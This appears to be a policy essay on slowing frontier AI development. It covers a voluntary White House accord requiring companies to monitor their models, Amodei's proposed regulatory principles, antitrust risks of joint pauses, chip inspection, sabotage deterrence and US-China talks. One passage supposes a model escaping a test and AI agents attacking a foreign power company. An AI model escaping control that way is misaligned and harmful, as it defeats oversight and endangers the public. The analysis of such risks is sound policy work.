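On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check these controls, and an independent board committee would receive both sets of findings.

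The companies met White House officials on December 3 and set dates for some of these steps, according to CNA (2026). By December 31 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors, and announce how they will put the controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" for the board committees to meet by then.

The accord deals mainly with detection. Each company can choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord imposes no legal penalty and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Its deadlines do make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, because after December 31 rivals can ask who its auditor is.

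### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes all five.

| Principle | What the law would do | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents | None directly |
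| Testing and auditing | Require tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, and let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Can stop a particular model |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees | None directly |
| Waiting period | Bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides so | Slows every company it covers |
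| Safety standards that rise with capability | Let the authorities block training or deployment when a model reaches a certain capability without matching safety and security | Can stop a company until its safety work catches up |

Enforcing the waiting period requires evaluators inside the company, because customers can see when it releases a model but not when its researchers start using the model to design the next one. The power to block training then provides a penalty that a company can't easily dismiss, since it could lose much of its lead.

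A legal waiting period would also remove one reason for breaking a voluntary one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, and an American rival that doesn't wait could gain on it. If the law made both wait 60 days, neither would lose ground to the other by obeying, though the law wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

A 60-day waiting period would probably delay dangerous AI by months rather than years. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimated its effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

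| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delay isn't longer because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The two analyses rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement doesn't make the figures much more reliable.

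The estimates may also be too high. Lifland assumed the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous. Under Amodei's wording, the wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research.

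Other critics doubt that the tests and reports would have much effect. A risk report is most useful when the company writing it wants to find problems, and thezvi worries that a company could satisfy the rules on paper while ignoring their purpose. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, in addition to the policy it uses for itself.

Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new law. Damages could be many times larger than a 3% fine. But they come after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns, so they would do less to deter a developer from risking a worldwide disaster than an ordinary accident.

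### Whether the rules protect the leading companies

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks the proposal would benefit the companies it is supposed to restrain. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

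The objection fits some of the principles better than others. A new company would find it harder than Anthropic to afford audits, evaluators and approval before training. The waiting period would probably hurt the leader most, because its newest model is the most likely to count as significantly more capable, and a rival could use the wait to catch up. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups wouldn't have to follow them unless they tried to compete there.

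Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that can stop one company's training can give that company's competitors a large advantage, and officials may expect a job in the industry later. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a well-defined procedure so that they aren't arbitrary or secretive. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of measuring these risks is so poor, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

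Some politicians think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would limit development more directly than any waiting period, but officials would still need to recognise superintelligence before a company finished building it.

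### When a pause looks like a cartel

Developers who don't want to wait for Congress could agree among themselves to slow down. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because such an agreement resembles a cartel that restricts output to keep prices high. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But when competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it.

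*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) shows how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger.

Companies that each decide for themselves whether to stop face little legal risk, because they have made no agreement, but they have no assurance that their rivals will stop too. A contract to stop together would give them that assurance, but a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

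A pause works better if companies commit to it, notify each other, allow checks and penalise anyone who breaks it. The real quagmire, according to Felstead, is that all these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Courts might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would lead to dangerous work. The judges said Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI development, since the possible harm is much greater and falls mostly on people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years testing this in court.

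The legal risk changes the payoffs even if the companies would eventually win in court. Suppose a joint pause exposes each company to expected legal costs of 1 point a round. R falls from 3 to 2, and the discount factor needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the expected cost were above 2 points, the companies would prefer racing to pausing together.

### Buist v. Anthropic

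On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. They want the court to bar the alleged agreement and award treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes that loss as a fall in the value of their subscriptions.

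Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their case from press reports and executives' public statements. They haven't produced secret emails or minutes of a meeting. They claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", but they don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

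Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead anyway.

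These statements show that the companies talked, but it is less clear that they agreed to limit anything. They could work together on safety without promising to train models more slowly, and each company may have paused for its own reasons. The public evidence seems weakest against SpaceXAI, since Musk only endorsed the essay.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, November 16, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the four companies had an agreement or broke the law.

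Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that in November four nonprofit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are also being sued for allegedly slowing down. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including their computers. If the nonprofits won, the companies would be bound by a court order rather than by an agreement with each other.

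### Whether to grant an exemption

The case for an exemption is that companies need commitments and checks to hold back together credibly, but these put them at legal risk. A narrow exemption could let them share the results of dangerous-capability tests and stop for a limited time when a model fails, while still prohibiting any discussion of prices, customers or ordinary product releases. Felstead favours such a narrow mechanism, with conditions to stop companies from using it to hide collusion. He opposes a general exemption because a few companies already dominate much of the AI industry.

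There are also ways to do without one. Each company can pause by itself, publish what it has learned, and let in evaluators. The companies can also jointly ask the government for rules, which even the Buist plaintiffs say they don't oppose. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of danger, a company that stopped would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but doesn't expect it soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a safety agreement by the rule of reason, though their guidance wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

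Whether the companies deserve an exemption depends on how they would use it. Customers pay for models that keep improving, and four companies that agreed to improve them more slowly could save a lot of money. Leniency encourages price-fixers to report each other, but it would be little help against an agreement announced openly. I think legislation is better than an exemption because it can apply to companies that would never join an agreement and lets someone other than the leading developers decide when a pause ends.

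### Inspecting computing power

No legislature or court has authority over every country. If a government promises to slow AI development and breaks its promise, nobody can fine it, so the other side has to detect the violation itself and decide how to respond.

Computing power is the easiest thing to inspect. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. In a 2025 report, researchers at the Oxford Martin School examined how states could verify AI agreements. In principle, inspectors could count the chips a country has bought, compare that total with the number in its declared data centres, and check whether the machines there were training a forbidden model or serving customers.

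Inspection can help even if it sometimes misses a secret project. In the LessWrong model with a 20% chance of disaster, a Row that considered losing as bad as the disaster needed to be 80% sure that Column would pause before agreeing to pause itself. Suppose Row is initially 60% sure that Column has no secret project, and inspectors would find such a project 70% of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, Row can be 83% sure, which is enough for it to pause. If they would find a project only half the time, a clean inspection raises Row's confidence to 75%, which is too low for Row to stop racing.

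Counting chips has limits. A country may have bought some secretly or stockpiled them before the agreement, and developers can divide a training run among smaller sites. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. It is easier to claim an innocent purpose for a warehouse of computers than for a uranium enrichment plant.

Better methods also make a fixed limit on chips less useful over time. If the number of chips needed for a given capability halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need 12,500 in three years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and would eventually be searching for projects small enough to fit in ordinary data centres.

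An inspector who can see exactly what a chip is doing may learn valuable secrets, but one who sees only how much electricity it uses may learn too little. Governments could use equipment that shows whether a training run breaks the rules without revealing the model or its data, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it. Inspecting private companies raises a similar problem, but here the owner of the secrets may be a state with an army and an intelligence service.

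### Paying for inspection

Governments may accept inspection if they get something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, partly in exchange for help obtaining peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer medicines developed with AI, access to advanced models, or a share of the profits.

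Suppose Row and Column each receive an extra point for every round in which both cooperate, and lose this bonus permanently if either defects. This raises R from 3 to 4 and lowers the discount factor needed for grim trigger from 0.5 to 0.25. Someone has to provide the benefit, but it can also persuade a country that is ahead in the race to stop when it would otherwise refuse.

If the extra point comes from advanced chips, those chips may also help a cheat build AI faster. T might then rise from 5 to 6, and the required discount factor would be 0.4. A country could also accept the benefits until it was ready to leave the agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

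The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. He believes keeping China further behind would give American developers more time to be careful. This may work while the controls are effective, but they also give China a reason to see American proposals for restraint as a way of protecting America's lead. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, though it would then lose some of the extra time.

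### The threat to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a harsher form of enforcement. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to dominate others with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

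The proposal partly answers Hunter Ash's objection that a country has nothing to retaliate with if it agrees not to build superintelligence. Such a country could use hackers or missiles against one that broke the agreement. A state that expects to lose its data centres if it races has less to gain from racing, and no world government has to impose the penalty.

But a state would carry out the threat only if it expected to be better off afterwards. Suppose Row would lose 50 points if a rival succeeded. Sabotage has a 60% chance of preventing that success and a 20% chance of starting a war in which Row would lose 100 points. If the rival would otherwise succeed with probability p, sabotage reduces Row's expected loss from the rival's success by 30p points but adds an expected loss of 20 points from war. Row should therefore sabotage the rival only if p is above two thirds.

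This makes the threat least believable early on, when sabotage would be easiest. A new project may have only a 30% chance of success, so a rational Row would leave it alone. By the time success looks likely, the rival may have copied the model to several secret sites. If this cut the chance of successful sabotage to 40%, Row would gain nothing by attacking, even if the rival were certain to succeed. Row might attack anyway out of fear or anger, and a rival that believed this might hold back, but neither side could count on it.

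The threat also requires good information. The attack that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent is hard to miss, but a bid for AI dominance may look like ordinary commercial research until late in the process. Governments may also disagree about when research becomes such a bid.

If Row secretly destroys a rival's training run, the rival may blame a software fault and not learn that its next run could also be attacked. Claiming responsibility would make later threats clearer but give the rival a stronger reason to retaliate. Any state that expects sabotage has an incentive to hide its data centres, speed up development, or attack the other side's data centres first. Hidden sites would also make inspection less effective.

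Sabotage therefore seems more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one. Inspectors could provide clearer evidence of violations, and states could respond first by cutting off benefits or chip supplies. But if a state breaks the agreement when its AI project is nearly finished, these milder penalties may take effect too late.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

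After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November. Amodei welcomed the channel as a step towards further cooperation.

It could help with attribution. If AI agents from one country attacked a power company in the other, officials could explain that a model had escaped from a test before anyone mistook the incident for an act of war. The other government might not believe them, especially if they had kept earlier incidents secret. Neither a hotline nor a series of talks limits how fast anyone develops AI.

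Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland notes that Amodei says little about the role of international coordination in reducing them. Lifland expects safety work to take many more years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would first pause AI research to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

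If the United States paused before the talks, it would lose development time whether or not China responded. Accepting that loss would give China stronger evidence of American intentions than a promise to pause later. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The United States could resume once it saw that China was still racing, but without inspectors it would have to rely on spies and satellites to find out.
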